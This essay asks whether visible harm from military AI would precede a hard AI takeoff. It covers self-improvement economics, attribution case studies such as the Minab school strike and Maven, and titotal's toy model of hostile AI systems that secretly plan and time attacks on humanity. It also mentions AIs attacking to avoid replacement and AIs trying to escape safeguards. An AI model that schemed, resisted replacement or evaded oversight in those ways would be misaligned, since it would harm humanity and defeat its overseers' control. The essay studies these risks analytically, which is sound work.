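# Would harm from military AI come before a hard takeoff, and would the order matter?

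## The two scenarios and the question of which comes first

An AI takeoff is a rise in artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human-level abilities to superintelligence, meaning AI with abilities far beyond the human level. Nobody has seen a takeoff, and researchers disagree about whether one would last days or many years. Armed forces already use AI in war, where its mistakes can kill people whether or not a takeoff happens.

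These facts suggest two scenarios. In one, military AI causes visible harm years before any sudden jump to superintelligence, so governments have time to learn from the harm. In the other, the jump comes first, or too soon after the harm for anyone to act on it.

### What a takeoff is

I. J. Good described the basic mechanism in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Most writers now call the process behind it recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses that term for any case in which AI helps to build better AI, even if people still do almost all of the work or the gains soon peter out.

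According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the improvement can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, as long as the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. It doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code.

In this loose sense the process is already under way, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Nobody knows whether the loop can become strong enough to keep speeding up without more researchers or more computers.

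Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition for that. They start from algorithmic efficiency: the less computing power it takes to train an AI to a given level, the higher the efficiency. A gain in efficiency affects the search for further gains in two ways. It changes how hard the next discovery is, often for the worse, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the research. Now hold the number of researchers and computers fixed, and suppose that efficiency rises by 1%. If new improvements then arrive more than 1% faster, growth accelerates. If they arrive less than 1% faster, growth slows down and the loop fizzles out. In symbols, acceleration requires

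a + (b × c) > 1

where a is the direct effect of efficiency on further discovery, b is the effect of AI capability on discovery, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. Each is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Take some invented values: with a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the sum is 0.7 and the loop fizzles. Double b, so that AI becomes twice as useful to research, and the sum is 1.1.

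Nobody has good measurements of the real values. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made what they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate, using an index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual gain at about 9%. They add that this gain seems to be rising, and that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

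A sum slightly above 1 means only that growth speeds up, possibly over many years, so crossing that threshold would not be enough to make a takeoff sudden. The best-known argument for a sudden takeoff comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the effort put into making a system smarter, divided by the difficulty of doing so. At first people supply most of the effort. Past a point he calls the "crossover", the AI supplies most of it, and because a smarter AI does the work better, the effort grows with every gain. If the difficulty grows more slowly than the effort, the AI improves quickly. The guide expresses doubt about this argument. One reply in the discussion beneath it is that developers will probably have used up the easy gains, such as buying more hardware or letting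 the AI read the internet, well before AI reaches the human level.

Those who expect a gradual rise also point to things that more intelligence cannot quickly supply. Experiments use computing power and training needs good data. People may have to go on doing the parts of research that AI does badly, such as judging which ideas deserve a try. Any of these shortages could weaken the loop as it runs. Ord draws attention to another limit, the "generation time", which is how long one trip around the loop takes. Suppose that every new model needs three months of design, training and testing. Ability then rises in three-month steps, and the curve can never become vertical, however big the steps get. (Two enormous steps in half a year would still be abrupt.)

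### How fast, and how soon

A hard takeoff lasts days to months, which is too short for institutions to respond while it happens. In a slow takeoff, the same increase in AI capability takes years, and its economic and military effects are visible along the way. Other writers use different thresholds. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow only if it takes decades or centuries, so most of what is now called slow takeoff would be moderate on his scale.

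The speed of a takeoff is separate from its start date. A takeoff that starts in 2027 could last eight years, and one that starts in 2045 could be over in a week. People in the field usually use "timelines" to mean dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the word for forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work, and those forecasts differ widely.

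MichaelA's *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates speed and date from order. People who want a technology to develop more slowly may want it to arrive in small steps, to arrive later, or to arrive after something else that makes it safer. MichaelA had in mind the order of technologies, but the distinction also applies to the order of a harm and a takeoff. A later takeoff, even a hard one, leaves more years in which military harm could come first. Smaller steps give people more chances to notice a danger while it is still manageable. Ord makes the converse point that if recursive self-improvement produces larger jumps from one model to the next, society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI.

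In a slow takeoff, military harm might well occur partway through, as one of the takeoff's visible effects, which makes it less clear whether the harm came "before" the takeoff. The question of order is clearest when the takeoff is hard.

### Military AI

Military AI is AI that armed forces use in operations, whether it advises people or acts by itself. The *Frequently asked questions* on the subject from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, include logistics, surveillance and cyber operations. Most of the debate about harm, though, concerns AI that helps to choose targets or attacks them.

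A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets while a person makes the formal decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe a reported use in which the software compares data on people's daily habits with data on people the army already suspects, and lists those who match as possible targets. An officer reads the list and decides whether to attack.

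An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. For example, once its crew has switched it on, a close-in defence gun fires when its sensors detect something that fits the profile of an incoming missile. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts such guns among the autonomous weapons already in use. It also counts mines, which contain no AI, so not every autonomous weapon is military AI.

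If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. The ICRC doesn't class decision-support systems as autonomous weapons because a human makes the decision. The same machine can fall into either category depending on how it is used. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which leaves the decision to engage a target to its operator in manual mode but engages independently in "auto-fire" mode. They also warn that a person who relies too heavily on the software can end up passively approving whatever it recommends, while formally still making the decision.

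### Warning shots and what they warn of

The larger danger people fear from a takeoff is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

One feared route to such an outcome is loss of control, in which AI acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Writers on weapons use nearly the same term for something else. When the ICRC warns of a loss of human control over the use of force, its concern is that whoever activates an autonomous weapon cannot know in advance whom or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. If a defence gun fired on a friendly aircraft but stopped firing when its crew shut it down, that would be a failure of control in the ICRC's sense, but not in the sense that matters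 for a takeoff, because the crew could stop it.

A warning shot is a smaller event that might alert people to a larger danger. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an explainer for newcomers, traces the term in AI safety writing to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano and distinguishes two uses. In the broad sense, a warning shot is any AI-caused event that inspires concern, even if nobody gets hurt, such as when an AI tries to break out of its safeguards and its developers catch it in time. In the narrow sense, only a disaster on the scale of mass death qualifies. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* uses the narrow sense, reserving the term for a global catastrophe and calling anything milder a "warning sign", though it notes that people often treat the two terms as synonyms. A mistaken air strike that kills one family could be a warning shot in the broad sense but not the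 narrow one.

Some of these definitions already include the claim that warning shots help. On the EA Forum's wording, a catastrophe is a warning shot only if it reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes, so nobody could ask whether warning shots help. A safer definition is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of existential catastrophe, that *could* lead people to act against a larger danger. Whether they do act is then an empirical question.

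### The question in three parts

"Which comes first?" bundles together three questions that can have different answers.

1. Does military AI cause visible harm before a hard takeoff starts?
2. If it does, does the harm direct attention toward the possibility of a takeoff, or away from it and toward nearer problems such as faulty targeting?
3. Does the harm produce binding, enforced rules that cover a takeoff and take effect before it begins?

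A yes to the first leaves the others open. Two invented timelines show how.

**Timeline A.** In March 2027 a targeting program mistakes a wedding convoy for a military one, an officer approves the strike, and 150 people die. The story leads the news for weeks. In 2028 a dozen governments agree that two officers must independently check every target that software proposes, and by 2029 their armies follow the rule. In January 2032 the AI systems at a private company begin to improve one another with little human help, and within six weeks they are far more capable than any human.

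The harm came almost five years before the takeoff. People noticed it, governments responded with a rule, and the rule did what its drafters wanted. But it covered officers and target lists, not a company's research, so the takeoff went exactly as it would have if the convoy had arrived safely.

**Timeline B.** In May 2030 a swarm of autonomous drones keeps attacking a city after its operators order it to stop, and 3,000 people die. This time governments see the attack as a small example of a worse danger. In June they start work on a treaty to limit how much companies may use AI to do AI research, and they expect it to take effect in eighteen months. A hard takeoff begins in September and is over by the end of October.

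Here too the harm came first and drew attention to the right danger, but the takeoff began fifteen months before the treaty was due to take effect. If the drone attack had happened earlier, in May 2028, and work on the treaty had still taken eighteen months, the harm would still have come first, but the limits would have been in force well before the takeoff began.

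## What harm military AI has done so far, and when the AI counts as its cause

By late 2026, people had died in attacks that armed forces planned with the help of AI. It is harder to say whether the AI caused those deaths, because the attacks also depended on intelligence analysts, commanders, databases and deadlines. Attribution is the judgement that AI, rather than people, data or procedures, caused a harm. Without some way of making that judgement, the claim that military AI has already killed people could mean anything from AI choosing the victims to an officer merely having the software open at the time.

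### Three tests of attribution

Three questions help to separate the possibilities.

1. Counterfactual: would the harm have happened without the system?
2. Malfunction: did the system itself err?
3. Reliance: did the system's speed or authority weaken human checking?

The case for calling the AI a cause is strongest when it made an error, a person relied on it, and the harm would not have happened without it. Often only some of these conditions hold. Suppose a program labels a bakery as an ammunition store, and an officer who would once have spent an hour on the question approves the strike in a minute. Nobody would have bombed the bakery without the program, so all three conditions hold. Now suppose the program finds a real ammunition store that every analyst had missed, and the explosion kills the baker next door. The baker would be alive without the program, even though it worked correctly.

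Or suppose that a clerk wrongly recorded the bakery as an ammunition store years ago. The program copies the record onto a target list, as it was designed to, and the officer, assuming that the program has checked the record, misses a chance to catch the clerk's mistake. Whether the bakery would have survived without the program depends on what the officer would have done instead.

That dependence is a general weakness of the counterfactual test. "Without the system" might mean that people do the same work by hand, take longer over it, or attack fewer targets, and each version can give a different answer. Several causes can also meet the test at once. The bakery would have survived if the clerk had kept better records, so showing that the AI made a difference doesn't rule out other causes.

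The tests also don't settle who should answer for a death. Military Times reported that Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told a panel in March 2026 that a commander would always bear the responsibility, never a machine or a software engineer. Even if she is right, a machine could still have made the death more likely.

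### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The county prosecutor's final count, from April, is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Many reports from March give an earlier figure of 168, which came from Iranian officials.

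The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. American records continued to list the site as a military facility.

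One American analyst noticed the changes and logged a note about them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* identifies that database as MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry. No published account suggests that AI helped create or preserve the entry.

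Planners turned such records into a list of targets to bomb using the Maven Smart System, an AI system made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, drone video and radar, in one interface. Maven can suggest targets, help to rank them, and work out which munitions and how much fuel a strike needs. Officers still make the formal decision, so it is a decision-support system. Before the attack on Iran, much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes instead of the hours it used to take staff. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

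The Minab site entered Maven under its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The site then went through what the military calls the "kill chain", the steps from intelligence to weapon launch, which normally involve imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military stayed high at every stage. Human reviewers were present, but all worked from the same wrong premise.

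Maven also contains Claude, Anthropic's language model, and accounts of its role in the campaign differ. In the most limited account, Claude scans and summarises documents. Military Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder goes further, reporting that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference matters for attribution because a lawyer who receives a finished justification may check less than one who has to write it. None of these accounts describes what Claude did, if anything, with the Minab record.

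### Two explanations of the same strike

In the days after the strike, many people blamed AI. On 18 March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign disagreed. They reasoned that a fixed site like the Minab compound would have come from a target list that Central Command has compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would also have checked the site again in the day or two before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked. Much of this account describes normal practice, from which the officials inferred what probably happened at Minab.

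Six months later, a Bloomberg News investigation, which also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), cited officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who described an accumulation of smaller failures. The government had demanded an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to check targets. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on it reviewed the site. Some personnel also relied too much on Maven's AI to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it's not clear why they expected it to do so.

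Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. After the strike, the company added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter.

The two accounts contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. The March sources mainly traced the mistake to a human record, while the September sources explained why nobody caught it, and their explanation involves the AI. The accounts do disagree about the final checks. The March account assumes that people looked carefully at each target shortly before the war, while the September account describes a headquarters rushing through more than a thousand of them. The Decoder adds that commanders can order extra "vetting" of the intelligence behind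 a target, and that nobody has established whether they did so here.

### How Minab fares on the three tests

The counterfactual test weighs against calling the AI the cause. The false record existed before planners loaded it into Maven. The naval division of the Revolutionary Guard was also high on Central Command's list of priorities, so a supposed naval facility might well have been a target even in a smaller attack that people planned by hand. The United States made a very similar mistake without AI in May 1999, when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong location, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

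Maven may have contributed to the strike by letting the military plan more targets in less time. If planning by hand had forced the military to plan fewer targets or take more time, someone might have examined Minab properly. But several earlier reviews had failed to correct the record, and the Los Angeles Times reports that even a check by the civilian-harm team might not have raised doubts. On the published evidence, the strike could easily have happened without Maven, though nobody can say how likely that was.

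There is no public evidence of a malfunction. Maven received a false classification and passed it on. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the software was for. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire has malfunctioned, but a silent thermometer has not, even if the householder thought it was an alarm. Palantir's position is that Maven, like the thermometer, was not meant to give a warning. Records of what Maven displayed, or of what Claude wrote about the site, could still change this conclusion.

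Reliance is the best supported of the three. Maven cut hours of work to minutes, and some of its users thought it was doing a check that it wasn't. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports the mission's view that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The finding on verification supports the claim that checking failed, but it doesn't show how much of the failure came from trust in software, because the deadline and the staff cuts would have weakened checking whatever software the headquarters used.

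The evidence for reliance also comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an inquiry whose report the Pentagon has not released. They may have reasons to stress software and staff cuts over their colleagues' mistakes, just as Palantir has commercial reasons to deny fault. Officials said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold the report until after the elections of 3 November. The report was still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

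Only the military has the facts that would settle most of the remaining dispute: whether anyone vetted the intelligence, how long each reviewer spent on the site, whether Maven showed how old the record was, and which supporting documents a language model wrote.

### Early Maven in Somalia and Syria

Maven was in use long before the war with Iran. The early version was mostly computer vision software, which picks out people, vehicles and other objects in images and drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, dates Maven's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. By then, American forces had been raiding and bombing insurgents in Somalia, chiefly al-Shabaab, for more than a decade.

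Shabibi found that civilian harm from American operations in Somalia increased around the introduction of Maven. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version he published in The Intercept, also reports no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Nobody outside the military can check this strike by strike, because the number of attacks that used Maven's algorithms is still secret. The finding therefore shows only that harm rose while Maven was available, and much else changed in the same period.

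The biggest change was in policy. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules meant to protect civilians from American strikes. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"), citing the Guardian, gives 219 strikes for Trump's first term and 51 for Joe Biden's. The drop under Biden came after Maven's introduction, so political decisions can evidently greatly change the number of strikes whatever software is in use. More strikes under looser rules would probably kill more civilians even if Maven had no effect.

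Civilian deaths are also hard to count. US Africa Command acknowledges that its strikes in Somalia have killed six civilians. Airwars, according to the same Al Jazeera report, has recorded 103 incidents that may have killed as many as 170. With a gap that wide, a change in how many deaths become known could be mistaken for a change in how many people die.

A stronger study would compare civilian deaths per strike between strikes that used Maven and strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the military could supply the records. Until it does, the Somalia finding can't meet the counterfactual test, and no one can tell from a rise in total harm whether the software erred or officers trusted it too much. The finding is some evidence against the claim that Maven visibly made the campaign safer for civilians, but the factors that could have produced the rise without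 Maven could also hide a benefit from it.

One incident provides better evidence about cause. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. A farm worker named Barakat was passing about 300 metres away in a vehicle with two friends. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review.

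If this account is right, Barisha meets the counterfactual test more clearly than Minab does. No person had seen the vehicle, so without the software the men would probably have driven home, though someone might have spotted them a minute later. But the software correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal mistake was judging the people in it to be a threat, and according to Shabibi, the commander ordered the attack. It is not known whether the alert made the commander less careful.

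Barisha also shows that the public can know about a harm for years without knowing that AI played a part in it. Journalists reported the deaths within weeks, but Maven's role became public only with Manson's book in 2026. For almost seven years, nobody outside the military could have treated the attack as a warning about AI.

### Patriot, Kargu-2, Lavender and Ukraine

The clearest case of a system's own error dates from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew, who believed they were the target, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery crew's training had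 focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. All three tests therefore point towards the system as the cause. It misclassified the Tornado, the crew had little time or training to doubt it, and without the false alarm they would have had no reason to fire. It is harder to say whether Patriot counts as AI. In 2003 it sorted objects by fixed criteria that engineers had chosen, such as speed and flight path, and it learned nothing from data. The case shows that deferring to a machine's classification can be fatal, but it's weak evidence about the AI systems that armed forces use now.

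The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone that can circle over an area and then dive at a target. A United Nations panel of experts on Libya wrote in March 2021 that such weapons had hunted down retreating fighters the year before, and that their programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own target, though many news stories reported this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer says that an operator has to approve an attack. The counterfactual test can't be applied without a confirmed death, and the panel described no malfunction. If the drones did attack by themselves, reliance on the software could not have weakened a human check, because whoever launched them had already given up that check.

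The evidence about Lavender, an Israeli system, is mostly testimony. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and used its output anyway. At that rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

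If the officers are right, Lavender comes closer than Maven to meeting all three tests. The system erred often, a 20-second review is hardly a check, and analysts probably couldn't have produced so many names so quickly by hand. Yet people decided to accept the error rate, to bomb suspects in their homes and to tolerate the deaths of those around them. These decisions could have killed many civilians even if every name on the list had been correct. The officers described routines and rates, so their accounts don't show which deaths came from false matches.

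In Ukraine the most common form of autonomy is narrower. An operator picks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, that this raises the hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Finding the target is harder for software. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company and the other Ukrainian drone makers that Military Times spoke to leave the final decision to a person, to avoid hitting civilians.

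Some reports describe drones that go further. New Scientist, for example, reported in October 2023 that Ukrainian quadcopters were attacking vehicles on their own. These reports rest largely on what the makers say, and wreckage rarely shows whether a person or the software chose the last target.

By Bondar's figures, AI easily meets the counterfactual test in Ukraine, since many of the soldiers these drones hit would otherwise have escaped. But the operators intended to kill them. The drones did not malfunction, and where a person picks the target, the software need not weaken anyone's judgement about whom to attack. AI can therefore add greatly to the killing in a war without causing anything people would recognise as an AI accident.

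### Whether AI targeting spares civilians

Defenders of these systems reply that a list of accidents is one-sided because nobody hears about the mistakes that software prevents. AI can take in more information than a tired analyst and compare thousands of images for signs that a building's use has changed. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab mistake, and compares military AI to self-driving cars, which sometimes cause horrific accidents but on balance drive more cautiously than people and have far fewer fatal accidents.

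Researchers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers by counting crashes per mile. To make a similar comparison for AI targeting, they would need to know how many strikes used AI, how many civilians those strikes killed, and the same two figures for comparable strikes without AI. Armed forces don't publish these numbers, and in many cases they may not collect them.

The positive evidence is thin. The source who described Maven's new checking feature to Bloomberg said it had already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging. But the source gave no number and did not say whether any of the flagged sites turned out to be civilian.

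Some older test results point the other way. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting system was about 25% accurate in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are weak evidence about the Maven of late 2026. They also measure whether software can recognise an object in a picture, not whether a strike kills civilians, and at Minab the missiles hit the building they were aimed at.

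Even if AI makes strikes more accurate, it might not reduce the number of mistakes, because it also lets armies attack more targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army working by hand strikes 1,000 targets and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 20 mistakes. If it uses AI and gets only 1% wrong but strikes 5,000 targets, it makes 50 mistakes. In the war with Iran, the United States and Israel struck 13,000 targets within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that reviewers have very little time for each.

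Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing procedures. He thinks militaries could ask for tools that guard against it, but they rarely do. He also stresses the need to check afterwards what each operation hit, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the tools are reducing civilian harm or adding to it. The Pentagon made that check harder when it cut Central Command's civilian-harm staff from ten to one, just as the use of AI expanded.

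AI targeting could plausibly reduce or increase civilian deaths overall, but neither has been demonstrated so far. Military AI has clearly been involved in visible harm before any hard takeoff, including on a large scale at Minab. It is much harder to show that AI caused harm by itself. The best-documented example is a 2003 air-defence system that few people would now call AI, and the armed forces that used the modern systems hold most of the evidence that could settle whether those systems did so.

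## Arguments about which comes first

If any death in an attack that used AI counts as harm, military AI has already done harm, at Minab and elsewhere, before any hard takeoff. People still disagree about whether worse events would also come first, such as a targeting error that kills thousands of people or a military system that its operators cannot stop.

### The case that serious harm comes first

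The argument has three premises:

1. Developers build weaker AI systems before stronger ones, and armed forces use the weaker ones.
2. Armed forces at war accept systems that make serious mistakes.
3. When many flawed systems are in use, at least one will do serious damage before any AI is capable enough to defeat humanity.

Weaker systems are in use. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Avengers software flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage, and that Russia's Lancet attack drones carry an onboard computer that recognises targets in the last phase of flight. Nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous swarm, though the components are improving quickly.

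But a system can be in use for years without being able to cause a large disaster. Software that flags tanks, for example, may misidentify many of them and still be unable to kill thousands of people in an afternoon. A disaster on that scale before a takeoff would probably require AI with enough control over weapons to do great damage but too little ability to start one. Such AI would be around for years in a slow takeoff, but in a hard takeoff the most dangerous intermediate versions might exist for only a few weeks inside one company, and no army would have time to install them. The premise is therefore most likely to hold for harm that today's systems, or slightly better ones, could do in large numbers. Thousands of fairly simple drones might be enough to cause such a disaster.

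Kempkey and colleagues argue that time pressure and scarce resources could lead an army to use a system it knows to be faulty. If making AI more reliable also makes it slower or less capable, a side that fears losing the war may skip the extra work. The American headquarters that rushed through more than a thousand targets before the attack on Iran fits this description. Kempkey and colleagues also give the counterargument that an unpredictable weapon may wreck an operation or bring down a government, so commanders may prefer slower systems that they trust. Safety may also turn out to reduce performance only slightly, in which case there would be little to gain by skipping it.

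Which comes first may depend on who suffers from the mistakes. An army suffers directly when its drones attack its own troops or ignore an order, so it has a strong reason to fix those faults. It suffers much less when its software helps it bomb the wrong building abroad. Pressure probably makes armies more tolerant of errors that harm civilians than of failures of control, although in 2003 Patriot batteries killed three airmen on their own side within eleven days.

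### Many flawed attackers

The third premise depends on numbers. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, illustrates it with a toy model. (Leeroy Jenkins is a video-game player who rushes into a fight before his team is ready, and gets everyone killed.)

A model by titotal has a thousand AI systems that all secretly plan to attack humanity. Each needs to gather resources for ten years to have a good chance of winning, say 80%, but none of them knows this. Their separate guesses average ten years with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve. Each system attacks when the time it guessed is up, so the lowest guess determines when the first attack comes, even though most of the guesses are reasonable. Over many runs of the model, the first attack came most often after about 3.8 years, and never anywhere near ten.

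Each system is as likely to guess too low as too high. The first attack is properly prepared only if no system guesses too low, and the chance of that halves with each system added. It is one in eight with three systems, about one in a thousand with ten, and effectively zero with a thousand. In titotal's rerun with ten systems, the first attack came most often after about 7.5 years and was still almost always premature.

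In another version, AI improves as developers release new systems over five years. The preparation a system needs falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of systems' guesses about that need falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, from a system that had allowed itself 7.6 years too little preparation. The better planners were released too late to stop the worse ones from revealing the threat.

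But a competent system attacked first when titotal spread the releases over fifty years, let the preparation needed fall from a hundred years to one, and made the early guesses accurate to within about ten years. Even an early system that guessed thirty years too low would wait seventy years, whereas a system from the end of the period needs only one. When titotal cut the starting figure from a hundred years to seventy, the same bad guess gave a wait of forty years, and the first attack was premature again. So a competent system can attack first if capability rises quickly compared with how long the early systems intend to wait. A hard takeoff is an extreme case of this, and titotal accepts that the argument fails if AI goes from harmless to world-destroying too fast. But titotal replies that such a jump is very unlikely, and that AI below the level needed to start one could still attack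 early.

titotal warns that nobody should treat these models as predictions. Their most doubtful assumption is that the guesses are independent. If one company sells the same model to everyone, a thousand copies may share a single error, and the model then behaves as if it contained one system instead of a thousand. titotal's answer is to count successive versions separately: an eighth-generation model might rebel and get its maker shut down before the tenth generation exists.

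An AI might also refuse to attack until it was 99.999% sure of winning. But waiting is risky, because its owners may replace it, or a stronger AI with other goals may destroy it. A system that expects to lose everything soon might attack despite terrible odds. Training might also remove hostile systems before anyone releases them, so there would be no failed attacks to serve as warnings.

Military AI hasn't so far done harm by plotting, so the model applies to it only by extension. titotal extends it in two ways. In the first, people plan to seize a small country with AI-controlled drones. A realistic group would test its drones for ten years, but a gullible group believes the hype, tries after one year and fails. In the second, which requires no bad intentions, a drone built to kill only enemy soldiers mistakes the players at a paintball club for troops and bombs them.

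The paintball case is closest to the record, and the reasoning about extremes also applies to it. If armies use hundreds of targeting systems, the worst one matters more than the average one. Having many flawed systems makes an accident almost certain, but it doesn't make the accident huge, because the damage is limited by the weapons that the worst system can direct.

### The case that the jump comes first

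People who expect the takeoff first can accept that weak military AI systems will keep killing people by mistake. They claim that nothing much larger will happen before the takeoff, or that nobody will notice if it does.

A takeoff could happen on a company's own computers, while the company uses AI to improve AI, without any military or customer using the technology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known scenario of this kind in April 2025. *Introducing AI 2027* describes coding agents that start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, pass the human level around the middle of that year, and reach superintelligence by early 2028. This takes only months, so it counts as a hard takeoff. In the scenario, the American government realizes what is happening only in early 2027.

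Cunningham and colleagues describe how this sort of progress might go unnoticed. They distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding ways to train AI with less computing power, from the broad capabilities that most economic work requires. AI could improve very fast at the narrow tasks, which a computer can easily check, while remaining poor at messier ones. Its effects outside the company might then be small for a while, and armies would have no dramatically better system to misuse. But the same distinction also counts against a takeoff, because if the narrow gains never spread to broad abilities, the result is excellent programming software rather than superintelligence.

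A laboratory also cannot cut itself off from the world, because it has to pay for chips, electricity and data, largely with money from investors who hope for revenue. Cunningham and colleagues note that even small obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue and therefore further growth. Companies thus have good reason to sell each generation of AI, including to armies. Even in *AI 2027*, the government turns the leading companies into something like defence contractors before the takeoff is over.

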